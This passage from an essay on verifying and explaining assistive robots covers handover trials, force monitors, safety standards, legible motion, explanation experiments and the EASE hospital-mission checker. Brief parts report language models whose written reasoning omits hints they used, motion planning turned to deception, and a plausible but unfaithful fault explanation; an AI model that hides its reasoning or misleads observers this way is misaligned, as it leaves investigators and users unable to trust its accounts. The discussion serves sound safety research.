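A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a formal model, a physics simulation and a real robot to find such mistakes. The robot picked up an object, held it out to a person, and was supposed to let go once its sensors registered that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling. The target for factory use was a success rate of at least 95%.

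The formal model predicted that almost exactly 100% of handovers would succeed. In simulation, only 80 of 100 did, because the simulated robot kept dropping things, a possibility the model had left out. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, which was more often than the model assumed but less often than in the simulation.

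Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In two of the failures, the robot lost its grip. In the other ten, the sensors missed the person's pull or hand position, so the robot did not let go.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model changed almost nothing at first. The model let the robot read its sensors again and again until it got a good reading, whereas the measured rates were for whole handovers. Once the researchers allowed one reading per handover and added the dropped objects and a rare software crash, they got

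$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.88.$$

The four factors are the chances that the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the grip holds and the software doesn't crash. The corrected simulation succeeded in 439 of 500 runs, also about 88%. Since the researchers had tuned both models to the trial results, this agreement is not independent evidence for 88%. But they did learn from the method what each model had left out, and they also found the software crash, which happened once in the 500 simulated runs and never with the volunteers.

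The robot missed the 95% target, and it would probably do worse on a ward. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, none had a relevant disability, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. The researchers attributed the pressure sensor's errors to volunteers pulling more gently than usual, and a frail patient might pull that gently every time.

The trials never tested one of the most important safety requirements, that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready, because the volunteers were ready every time. The simulation checked this requirement in 53 runs and found no violation, but it counted a person as ready whenever the sensors registered that they were. The formal model gave a probability of 1 that the requirement would be met, but the researchers had assumed that the sensors never wrongly report readiness. These results therefore don't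 show whether the robot would let go of a cup of hot tea if the person had just looked away and the sensors still registered them as ready.

### Why learned policies are harder

All these methods are harder to apply when the robot runs a learned policy. Guide words need a flowchart with steps, but a learned policy may go straight from camera images to motor commands. Engineers can still ask what happens if the arm moves too late, but they can't trace the delay to a step they wrote.

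Formal models are hard to scale. Webster and colleagues needed more than 15,000 states to model a single handover, even without speeds or distances. A policy that reacts to every fold in a cardigan must handle vastly more situations. Engineers can treat the policy as a black box that snags the sleeve with probability $s$, but they then have to estimate $s$ from trials.

Trials are the most natural fit for a learned policy because they don't depend on knowing how the controller works. But a record without failures applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Retraining changes parameters throughout the policy, so an update that makes it better at folding towels could also change how it pulls a sleeve. Strictly, the count of 30,000 trials starts again from zero after each update. The policy may also behave differently in a home unlike those in the trials. This makes Figure's 56%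 success rate in 30 new homes useful, although it covers chores rather than physical contact.

The most promising way round the problem is to put a simple, hand-written monitor between the learned policy and the person. The policy decides how to move, and the monitor intervenes if the force gets too high. The two can then be tested separately. A manufacturer could use 300 clean assists to show that the policy pulls dangerously less than 1% of the time, and 300 deliberate snags on a dummy to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous pulls. Together, these 600 or so trials would support a claim of about one injury in 10,000 assists. Keeping the combined confidence at 95% would take around 740 trials.

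This works only if the snags on the dummy resemble those the policy causes. A monitor that measures force can't detect a thumb bending the wrong way under a gentle pull, and a dummy won't flinch. The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Still, testing with 300 realistic snags is much more practical than testing over 30,000 mornings with frail people, and the monitor's tests remain useful when the policy changes, as long as the new policy doesn't fail in new ways.

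### Standards and law in late 2026

Which rules apply depends on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. A household robot that isn't a medical device comes under ISO 13482:2014, the international safety standard for personal care robots. To meet it, the manufacturer must assess the risks, reduce them through design and protective measures, and warn users about those that remain. But Delgado Bellamy and colleagues found that the only physically assistive robots it covered were wearable exoskeletons. They found no standard with guidance on robots that have to touch people to do their task, such as helping someone dress. A 2025 draft revision widened the scope to service robots in general, so buyers should check which edition a certificate refers to.

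ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and includes much of an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool and the task, because a robot arm that is otherwise harmless becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. A company that builds a care robot around an industrial arm can reuse some of the evidence from that assessment. But the standard was written for workplaces and does not specify how much force is acceptable on an 85-year-old's arm at home.

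If the manufacturer intends the robot to compensate for an injury or disability, EU law treats it as a medical device. The manufacturer must then produce clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after sale. Rehabilitation robots also have a separate technical standard. Medical device regulation is the most demanding route and probably the right one for a robot that dresses people who can't lift their arms. But a company could avoid it by selling much the same machine as a household convenience, even if many buyers turn out to be frail.

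The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the 2006 directive remains in force until then. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions if their behaviour is "self-evolving". It is less clear how this applies to a learned control policy that stops learning before it goes on sale. A learned policy with a hand-written safety monitor may not need the outside assessment, since the learned part doesn't perform the safety function.

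The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties are not yet in force. As The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

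None of these rules sets a maximum number of injuries per 10,000 assists. The robot standards set reliability levels for safety functions such as an emergency stop, but even a stop that works every time is little help if the robot doesn't detect when it needs to stop. The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a hospital or family will usually have to ask the manufacturer how many trials support that argument.

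## Interpretability and its effect on trust

Interpretability, or explainability, is the degree to which people can understand what a robot does and why. A hospital can learn from test results how often an escort robot fails, but a patient can't learn from them why it has just stopped in the corridor. For this reason, Bersani and colleagues want robots to be interpretable as well as dependable. In several experiments, trust grew with understanding, as one might expect, but researchers have less often checked whether the extra trust was justified.

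### State, motion and reasons

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explainability, which means clarifying it. For example, a robot that helps people dress is transparent about its state if a light turns amber when cloth hides the person's elbow from its cameras. The person learns that something is wrong, but not what the robot will do about it. An explanation would give the reason for the robot's decision, such as "I've stopped because I can't tell where your elbow is."

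A robot's movements can also be easy to understand without words or lights. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. A patient on her way to the waiting room expects the robot to take the shortest corridor, so a sensible detour round a wet patch she hasn't noticed is unpredictable. Legible motion lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out early. An escort robot moves legibly if it drifts to the left of the corridor well before a left turn. A dressing robot does so if its gripper swings wide towards the left sleeve, which lets the person start raising the correct arm.

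A robot can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Nurses may find a linen robot predictable because it sets off at eight every morning, even though nobody on the ward knows why it leaves then.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Legibility is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups on a bedside table. Both are 30 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot is going for the right-hand cup, but the person watching doesn't know that.

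Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a goal seems less likely the bigger the detour the robot would be making if it were heading there. With distance as the measure of efficiency and no reason to favour either cup beforehand, the probability that the observer gives to a goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{-\beta\,(\text{distance travelled} \,+\, \text{distance left to } G \,-\, \text{direct distance from start to } G)}.$$

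The expression in brackets is the length of the detour, and $\beta$ is how strongly the observer expects efficiency. The legibility of a movement that lasts until time $T$ is the observer's probability of the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the movement with more weight on early moments:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}.$$

In the table, every 5 centimetres of detour makes a cup about 2.7 times less likely, and four moments represent the whole movement. The straight reach goes directly to the right-hand cup. The curved reach moves diagonally until the hand is in line with that cup, then goes straight ahead.

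| Moment | Weight | Probability of the right-hand cup, straight reach | Probability of the right-hand cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One third of the way through | 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Two thirds of the way through | 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Arrival | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average (legibility) | | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The curved reach is about 8% longer, 34 centimetres instead of 32, but a third of the way through the movement the observer is 84% sure of the goal. If the robot has chosen the wrong cup, the person has time to object.

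If the person had asked for the right-hand cup, though, they would expect the straight reach and might wonder about the curved one. Dragan and colleagues found in their experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict in this way. A robot would do best to move predictably when it and the person have agreed on what comes next, and legibly otherwise.

The formula would also reward extreme exaggeration. If the hand first swung 30 centimetres out to the right, the observer's probability after a third of the movement would rise to 0.96, although the path would be almost twice as long as necessary. A real person would probably suspect a fault, but the observer in the formula considers only the two cups. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how surprising the motion may become. In their tests with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made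 the motion more legible, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that it improves performance and makes people trust the robot more or feel more comfortable with it. She applies the same mathematics to deception, since a planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal can also lower it.

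### Who needs the explanation

Bersani and colleagues specify an explanation by what it explains, to whom, and in terms of which factors. In their example, a doctor wants to know what is tiring the patient. She might learn that when she and the robot both move fast, the effect on fatigue is strong, but only if the patient is unsteady on their feet. She can respond by walking more slowly. The explanation leaves out the robot's distance limits because they would mean nothing to her. A system administrator wants to know which settings affect the mission's chance of success. If the explanation shows that the fatigue limit matters but the maximum distance hardly does, the administrator knows to adjust the fatigue limit.

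A patient needs a much shorter explanation than either of them, and needs it immediately. "You look tired, so we're waiting two minutes, and there's a chair behind you" gives her a reason and something to do. A nurse at the other end of the ward mainly needs to know whether to come. An operator who looks after twenty such robots wants the fault codes that the nurse would ignore, along with patterns across hundreds of missions.

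After an injury, an investigator needs the raw record that the robot made at the time, including force readings, motor commands, the software version and any limit the robot reached. The robot's friendly explanations are of little use to the investigator, and the company that designed the explanations may be responsible for the injury.

People are more likely to want a robot to explain its behaviour when that behaviour surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) showed 33 students and academics scenarios with a kitchen robot and asked how surprising its behaviour was and whether they wanted it explained. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If 25% of people wanted one at a given level of surprise, about 52% would want one at the next level and 78% at the level after that. A robot that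 explained only its surprising actions would be less tiresome, but it would have to estimate what surprises each person. For example, an escort robot's detour around a wet patch would need explaining to a new patient but not to an orderly who had watched it take the same detour all morning.

Even people with the same role can need different explanations. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged guide robot with two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people in eye masks in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*. The blind or visually impaired participants preferred "near" or "coming up" to distances in metres, while some sighted participants liked the distances. Sighted participants also found frequent announcements overwhelming, which the blind or visually impaired participants did not report. Two people are too few to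 determine how a guide robot should talk, but their responses are a good reason not to base that decision on tests with sighted volunteers in eye masks.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. People wearing a glove with force sensors demonstrated the task 64 times on three bottles. From these demonstrations, the software learned a grammar of actions, which describes the sequences of steps (such as grasp, push, twist and pull) likely to open a bottle. The robot combined this grammar with a neural network, also learned from the demonstrations, that chose the next step from the forces on its gripper.

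The researchers then randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The other four also saw, respectively, a live diagram of the steps the robot was planning, a live picture of the forces on its gripper, both, and a sentence at the end that summarised why it had succeeded or failed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight.

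| What participants saw with the videos | Mean trust rating | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Summary sentence | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

The diagram of planned steps seems to account for most of the benefit, since adding the forces to it made almost no difference. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that explanations should describe the robot's steps as it takes them. The evidence is stronger for understanding than for trust. Five groups allow ten comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The two groups that saw the planned steps would still have predicted significantly better than the group that saw only the videos, but none of the differences in trust would be significant.

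It is also unclear whether more trust was good. All the participants had seen the robot succeed once and fail once. The counting formula would put its chance of success at 50%, so even the rating of 71.7 from the group without explanations looks generous. A rating out of 100 isn't quite a probability, and participants may reasonably have thought that a robot that had succeeded once was able to do the task. But those who saw the diagram rated the robot about ten points higher, even though its record was no better.

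The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust what they can predict. But someone could correctly predict that a robot is about to drop the bottle, and trust it less for that reason. It is more useful to keep the two measures separate, because predicting the robot's next step helps a person work with it, whatever they think of its abilities.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

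To find out whether explanations help people trust a machine at the right times, researchers have to include cases in which the machine is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 participants, who received advice on a screen rather than from a robot. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system with about the same accuracy as the participants suggested an answer and showed how confident it was. For some participants, it also explained its answer by highlighting the words that had counted most in a review or giving a short argument for its answer to a logic question.

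On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. Together they reached 89% when the system showed its confidence, and 88% when it also explained its preferred answer. The researchers found no significant gain from adding explanations to the confidence display in any of the three tasks. In the review tasks, an expert's explanations did no better than the system's own.

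The average combines two opposite effects. In the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI system's preferred answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the system was right and fell when it was wrong. In the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes themselves.

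Bansal and colleagues tried to keep the good effect without the bad one. When the system's confidence was low, it also highlighted the evidence for the other answer. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

A small rise in nurses' acceptance of a robot's suggestions could make their decisions more accurate and still do more harm than good. Suppose a robot advises nurses which patients can safely walk with it alone, and 95% of its suggestions are right. An explanation makes the nurses 10 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion. Out of 1,000 suggestions, they accept 95 more good ones and 5 more bad ones, a net gain of 90 correct decisions, so the explanation would look successful in a study of accuracy. But if each good suggestion saves 10 minutes and each bad one leads to a fall as harmful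 as losing 5,000 minutes, the explanation saves 950 minutes and does harm equal to losing 25,000.

A better measure is how much more often people follow good advice than bad advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports both rates. Among participants with previous experience of AI, written explanations worked best. These participants switched to the AI system's answer in 51.1% of the cases where switching would correct a mistake, and in 36.9% of the cases where it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The gap is about 14 percentage points, compared with 100 for perfectly calibrated participants.

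Long written explanations seem especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people tend to believe plausible-sounding text without closely checking its accuracy or consistency. As a remedy, it proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. That could stop a nurse from rejecting good advice, but the system would have to estimate how much she trusts it.

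### Recent experiments with robots

Getting advice from a screen is different from having a robot hold your sleeve or lead you down a corridor. The guide robot that Young and colleagues tested is much closer to the hospital mission. Each of the 12 participants held a handle on the robot's back and walked six times along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians, while a language model described what was happening in eight words or fewer. In one setting, it mentioned only obstacles, every three seconds. In another, it also mentioned the planned route. In the third, it mentioned both, used a longer memory of what the camera had seen, and spoke every two seconds.

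The second setting had the highest average trust rating, 3.81 out of 5. The more talkative third setting scored 3.49, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.063$). People's satisfaction with the explanations correlated very strongly with their trust in the robot ($r = 0.949$). This could mean that good explanations create trust, or that some people rate everything highly. None of the rated trips was silent, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped at all.

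The study also did not measure whether people's trust matched the robot's reliability, though it could have. In both settings in which the robot mentioned the route, it sometimes announced turns that weren't there. In all three settings, some people had minor collisions with walls or support beams that its cameras had not detected. One visually impaired participant nevertheless said that the robot "knew what it was talking about, it wasn't guessing". Both blind or visually impaired participants said its definite tone made it seem trustworthy, but the language model would have sounded just as definite about a turn that didn't exist. If it had said "there may be a turn ahead" when the evidence was weak, people might have trusted it less and been better off.

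In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a more worrying case, though their 176 participants watched videos of a physical robot instead of a live one. In the videos, a home healthcare robot tells its user to take their medication at 4 PM, but the user remembers 5 PM. When the user questions this, one version of the robot only repeats the time. Another gives a detailed explanation with system records, including an update made from an iPad through the family's shared account. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

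Most people (113) would have followed the robot, while 53 would have trusted the user's memory. Of those who chose between the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanation did change what people thought had happened. Half of those who got no explanation assumed that the user had remembered wrongly, compared with 22% of those who got one. The share who suspected that someone else had changed the schedule was 5% without the explanation and 35% with it. Some people therefore suspected interference but would still have taken the pill at the robot's time.

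Wang and colleagues call this a tendency to overtrust the robot. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the story which time was correct, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. The sensible response would have been to check with a pharmacist or look at the packet. The explanation contained a clue that should have prompted this, and a robot could prompt it explicitly by saying "someone changed this yesterday, so please check before you take it."

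An explanation may also take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better if it had. If a robot escorting a patient refuses to go faster, it should probably explain why, even if the patient's trust still falls at first.

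In other cases the effect wears off. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that explaining a mobile robot's behaviour affected trust at first, but that after several trials people who had received an explanation trusted the robot as much as those who hadn't. The researchers detected these changes by giving participants a second task while they supervised the robot. The changes did not show up in participants' survey answers, which is a problem for the many experiments that rely on a questionnaire after a single session.

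A robot's actions may affect trust more than what it says. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested expressions and apologies instead of explanations, and found that success quickly raised trust and failure sharply lowered it. Expressions after a failure made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. Verhagen also found initial evidence, in simulated tasks, that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they and the machine act jointly. If this holds for physical robots, someone might learn more about a dressing robot's limits by putting on one sleeve with it than by listening to it describe those limits.

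### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it, and faithful if it gives the actual cause of what the robot did. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a message in which a robot that has made a mistake says that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a member of staff has since cleaned the lens. If the real cause was an outdated map, this explanation would be just as plausible, and nobody would look for the fault.

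An explanation that predicts a robot's behaviour is useful to a patient even if it does not faithfully describe how the software works. If a robot says that it slows down near people, and it always does, the patient can plan around that. Faithfulness may therefore matter less to patients than to engineers. Researchers can test how well an explanation predicts behaviour as Edmonds and colleagues did, by asking people what the robot will do next. But an explanation that holds in ordinary use may fail when a thumb catches in the cuff. Prediction matters most in rare situations like this, and tests on typical cases give little assurance about them.

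In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read directly, rather than on black boxes, whose workings people can't follow. The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the simpler model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the simpler model misrepresents the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which those are. She denies that using readable models usually reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or the number of previous admissions.

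The escort robot's stopping rule meets Rudin's standard. When the robot says "I stopped because your fatigue passed 0.7", it is reporting the condition that made it stop. The explanation can still mislead, because the robot estimates the patient's fatigue and may get it wrong.

Her argument is harder to apply to the cardigan, because camera images and force readings from moving cloth don't come as a short list of meaningful quantities. The bottle-opening robot suggests a compromise, since its grammar of actions was both learned from data and readable. In 31 attempts on each of five bottles, the grammar alone and the neural network alone did not differ significantly, but the combination opened bottles significantly more often than either. Adding the readable grammar to the network therefore didn't hurt the robot's performance, but using the grammar alone would have.

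However, a robot that shows only part of what it is doing poses a particular danger. On the bottle whose cap the robot had to pinch at specific points, the network that responded to forces did better than the grammar, yet the diagram of planned steps raised trust more than the picture of forces did. The diagram accurately showed that the robot intended to pinch the cap, but not whether it was pinching in the right place, which was the part of the task most likely to go wrong. Similarly, a robot helping someone put on the cardigan could display "left sleeve, step 2 of 4" while the cuff is bending the person's thumb.

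### What people can read from a learned policy

Language models have made it much easier to give a robot fluent explanations. In the system that Young and colleagues built, other software detects obstacles and plans the route, and the language model only turns a list of both into a sentence. The model therefore has the real plan to describe, even if it sometimes describes it wrongly. A learned policy may have no such list, so a language model narrating the robot's movements would have to guess at the reasons, as a bystander would. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that explanations from language models can be clearer but carry risks, and that they can be so long that they interrupt what people are doing. It also cites evidence that a robot's body can convey its intentions better than speech.

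Some robots use a language model to decide what to do, and the model may write out its reasoning first. This text may leave out something that influenced the decision, even though it looks like a faithful explanation because it comes before the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in language models that were not controlling robots. They added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to give an investigator a robot's written reasoning as a record of why it acted.

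Researchers can also study a policy's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues examined two openly available policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They found patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. When they artificially strengthened those patterns, the robot's behaviour changed accordingly, in simulation and on a physical arm. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing verbal explanation, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause and saw the effect. But knowing where a policy represents "fast" does not explain why it pulled a sleeve at a particular moment, and the method is for engineers and would not help the person being dressed.

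A more practical option is to have the policy produce something people can inspect before it acts. In principle, NEO's owner could watch the video that 1X's newest model generates before the robot moves, and stop the robot if the video showed the wrong arm going into the sleeve. The movements might still not match the video, and people would soon tire of approving videos. For physical contact, the hand-written force monitor is probably the best source of explanations. If it is programmed to stop the robot when the pull reaches 35 newtons, the robot can accurately report that as the reason it stopped, even if nobody understands the policy that was controlling the pull.

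People also need to know when their understanding of a robot is out of date. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a learned policy may improve while its user still thinks of it as it was in the first demonstration, and that hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes the user more confident. It recommends structured first sessions in which people experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised, and studies that follow people's behaviour over repeated sessions. For a dressing robot, it would make sense to repeat the first session after every update that changes how the robot pulls, because the person may otherwise rely on explanations that are no longer true.

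## A hospital mission verified, predicted and explained

The Milan group calls its method EASE, short for exploration, analysis and explanation. Before a mission, EASE simulates it under many conditions to find out when it is likely to succeed, then trains a fast classifier on the results. During the mission, the classifier forecasts the outcome, and other software explains the forecast to the supervisor. In *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023) test EASE on the hospital mission, with its four services for the patient and the doctor. The evaluation ran entirely on a computer, without a robot or a patient.

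### A ward made of equations

The method starts with a list of mission factors, the variables that may change a mission's outcome.

| Whose | Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Free will | Focused, nominal or inattentive |
| Patient | Health | Healthy, sick or unsteady |
| Patient | Age | Young or elderly |
| Doctor | Starting position (two coordinates) | Anywhere in an area 50 metres by 8 |
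| Robot | Speed | 30 to 100 centimetres a second |
| Robot | Battery charge | 11.1 to 12.4 volts |

A configuration assigns one value to every factor, for example an elderly, healthy, nominal patient, a doctor at the far end of the ward, and a robot that drives at 40 centimetres a second on 12.2 volts. A modeller enters these values in a simple description language, along with the rooms and the order of the services, and software converts the description into a formal model. The group's intended users plan hospital workflows and may know nothing about formal models.

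The formal model consists of five stochastic hybrid automata, one each for the patient, the doctor, the robot, its battery and the controller. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. It is hybrid if quantities also change continuously within each state, following differential equations. It is stochastic if some of the moves, or some of the numbers in the equations, are random. The five automata run together and exchange signals. For example, when the controller sends the signal to walk, the patient's automaton can switch from "standing" to "walking" at the same instant.

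The patient's fatigue, $F$, runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, an earlier paper on the same model, use these equations for it:

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-F_0)\,e^{-\lambda t} & \text{while walking} \\ F_0\,e^{-\rho t} & \text{while resting} \end{cases}$$

Here $F_0$ is the patient's fatigue when the current walk or rest began, $t$ is the time since then, and $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are the rates at which she tires and recovers. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005 per second and $\rho$ is 0.01, and the controller stops her when her fatigue reaches 0.7 and lets her continue when it falls to 0.3. If she starts with no fatigue, she can walk for four minutes. She then rests for 85 seconds, but her next walk lasts less than three minutes because she is still a little tired when it begins.

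In the 2023 version, the two rates also vary randomly. Each time the patient starts or stops walking, the simulation draws a new rate from a normal distribution that depends on her age and health. Bersani and colleagues cite research on leg muscles during treadmill walking and on patients recovering from COVID-19 pneumonia.

Whether the patient cooperates is also random. If the controller suggests walking while she is standing and her fatigue is below the limit, she starts with a probability of 0.99 if she is focused and 0.95 if she is nominal. The paper gives no figure for an inattentive patient. The chance of following ten suggestions in a row would be about 90% for a focused patient and 60% for a nominal one. The patient may also start walking without being asked. To keep the model manageable, Lestingi and colleagues let people decide only when to start and stop, not where to go, so the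 model doesn't include a patient who wanders into the wrong room.

The robot accelerates, cruises and brakes, and its battery runs down as it drives. When it follows the doctor, it has no information about where the doctor is going.

### Estimating the chance of success

If $\tau$ is the designer's time limit and $s_i$ is true once service $i$ has succeeded, the requirement for the mission is

$$\psi = \Diamond_{\le \tau}\,(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge s_3 \wedge s_4),$$

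where $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Diamond_{\le\tau}$ means "at some point within $\tau$ units of time". An escort succeeds if the robot is close to both the destination and the patient, and the patient's fatigue is below the limit. A mission that frightened her could therefore count as a complete success.

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a formal model satisfies a property by running many random simulations of it. If 92 of 100 simulated missions meet the requirement, the estimate is 0.92. The tool needs enough runs to make the estimate trustworthy, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number that works for any mission. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate from $n$ independent runs, then

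$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738.$$

UPPAAL, the model checker the group uses, calculates Clopper-Pearson intervals instead. Such an interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed number of successes would not be too surprising. Its width depends on the results as well as the number of runs, which can save a lot of simulation. A 95% interval no wider than 0.1 needs only 36 runs if every run fails, but around 400 if about half of them fail.

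A configuration passes if the lower end of its interval is above a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, a configuration with an interval from 0.78 to 0.88 would fail, even though the mission probably succeeds more than 80% of the time. The rule errs on the side of caution, which is sensible.

Bersani and colleagues have published their code and data, but their paper does not state the threshold or time limit used in the evaluation, which together determine how many configurations pass. They count one configuration with an interval from 0.87 to 0.97 as a success, so the threshold was presumably below 0.87. A hospital that required 0.9 would have had to count the same configuration as a failure.

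### From seven minutes to 72 microseconds

There are too many configurations to check them all. The patient's three factors have 18 combinations, and trying just ten values for each of the other four factors would bring the total to 180,000 configurations. The model checker took an average of 436 seconds per configuration, so checking them all would take one computer two and a half years.

Bersani and colleagues therefore checked two random samples of 500 configurations. They trained several kinds of classifier on the first sample to predict from the seven factors whether a configuration would pass. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen passing configuration above a randomly chosen failing one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

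| Classifier | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.988 |
| XGBoost, a related method | 0.985 |
| Random forest | 0.974 |
| Decision tree | 0.926 |
| Logistic regression | 0.760 |
| Neural network | 0.603 |

The group chose the gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. People can't follow the combined trees, so the model's predictions need separate explanations. A single decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read directly. By Cynthia Rudin's argument for readable models, the group should at least have asked whether scoring 0.988 instead of 0.926 justified giving up a model people can read.

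The reason to use a classifier is speed. If a patient turns out to be unsteady halfway down the corridor, a supervisor can't wait seven minutes to learn whether the mission is still feasible. The gradient boosting machine takes 72 microseconds, which is about six million times faster.

The price is some errors. The researchers used the second sample to compare the classifier's forecasts with the model checker's verdicts (the published counts add up to 501, one more than the sample):

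| Model checker's verdict | Forecast to fail | Forecast to succeed | Share forecast wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 294 | 13 | 4.2% |
| Succeed | 12 | 182 | 6.2% |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.026 and a false negative rate of 0.024, which are the 13 false positives and 12 false negatives divided by all 501 configurations. But a false positive rate normally means the share of failing cases that a test wrongly passes. The classifier predicted success for 13 of the 307 failing configurations, or 4.2%, and failure for 12 of the 194 successful ones, or 6.2%. These are still good results, but the error rates are about twice as high as the published ones.

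A nurse who has just seen a forecast of success needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong. The classifier forecast success 195 times and was wrong 13 of those times, or once in 15.

This figure depends on how often missions fail, and about 61% of the random configurations did. If only 10% of missions failed on a real ward and the error rates stayed at 4.2% and 6.2%, then out of 1,000 missions the classifier would correctly warn of about 96 failures and miss about 4, so its forecasts of success would be very reliable. But it would give about 56 false alarms, more than a third of all its warnings.

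### What the plots show

EASE explains the classifier with partial dependence plots, which show how a factor affects forecasts on average, and with LIME, which shows what mattered for a single forecast.

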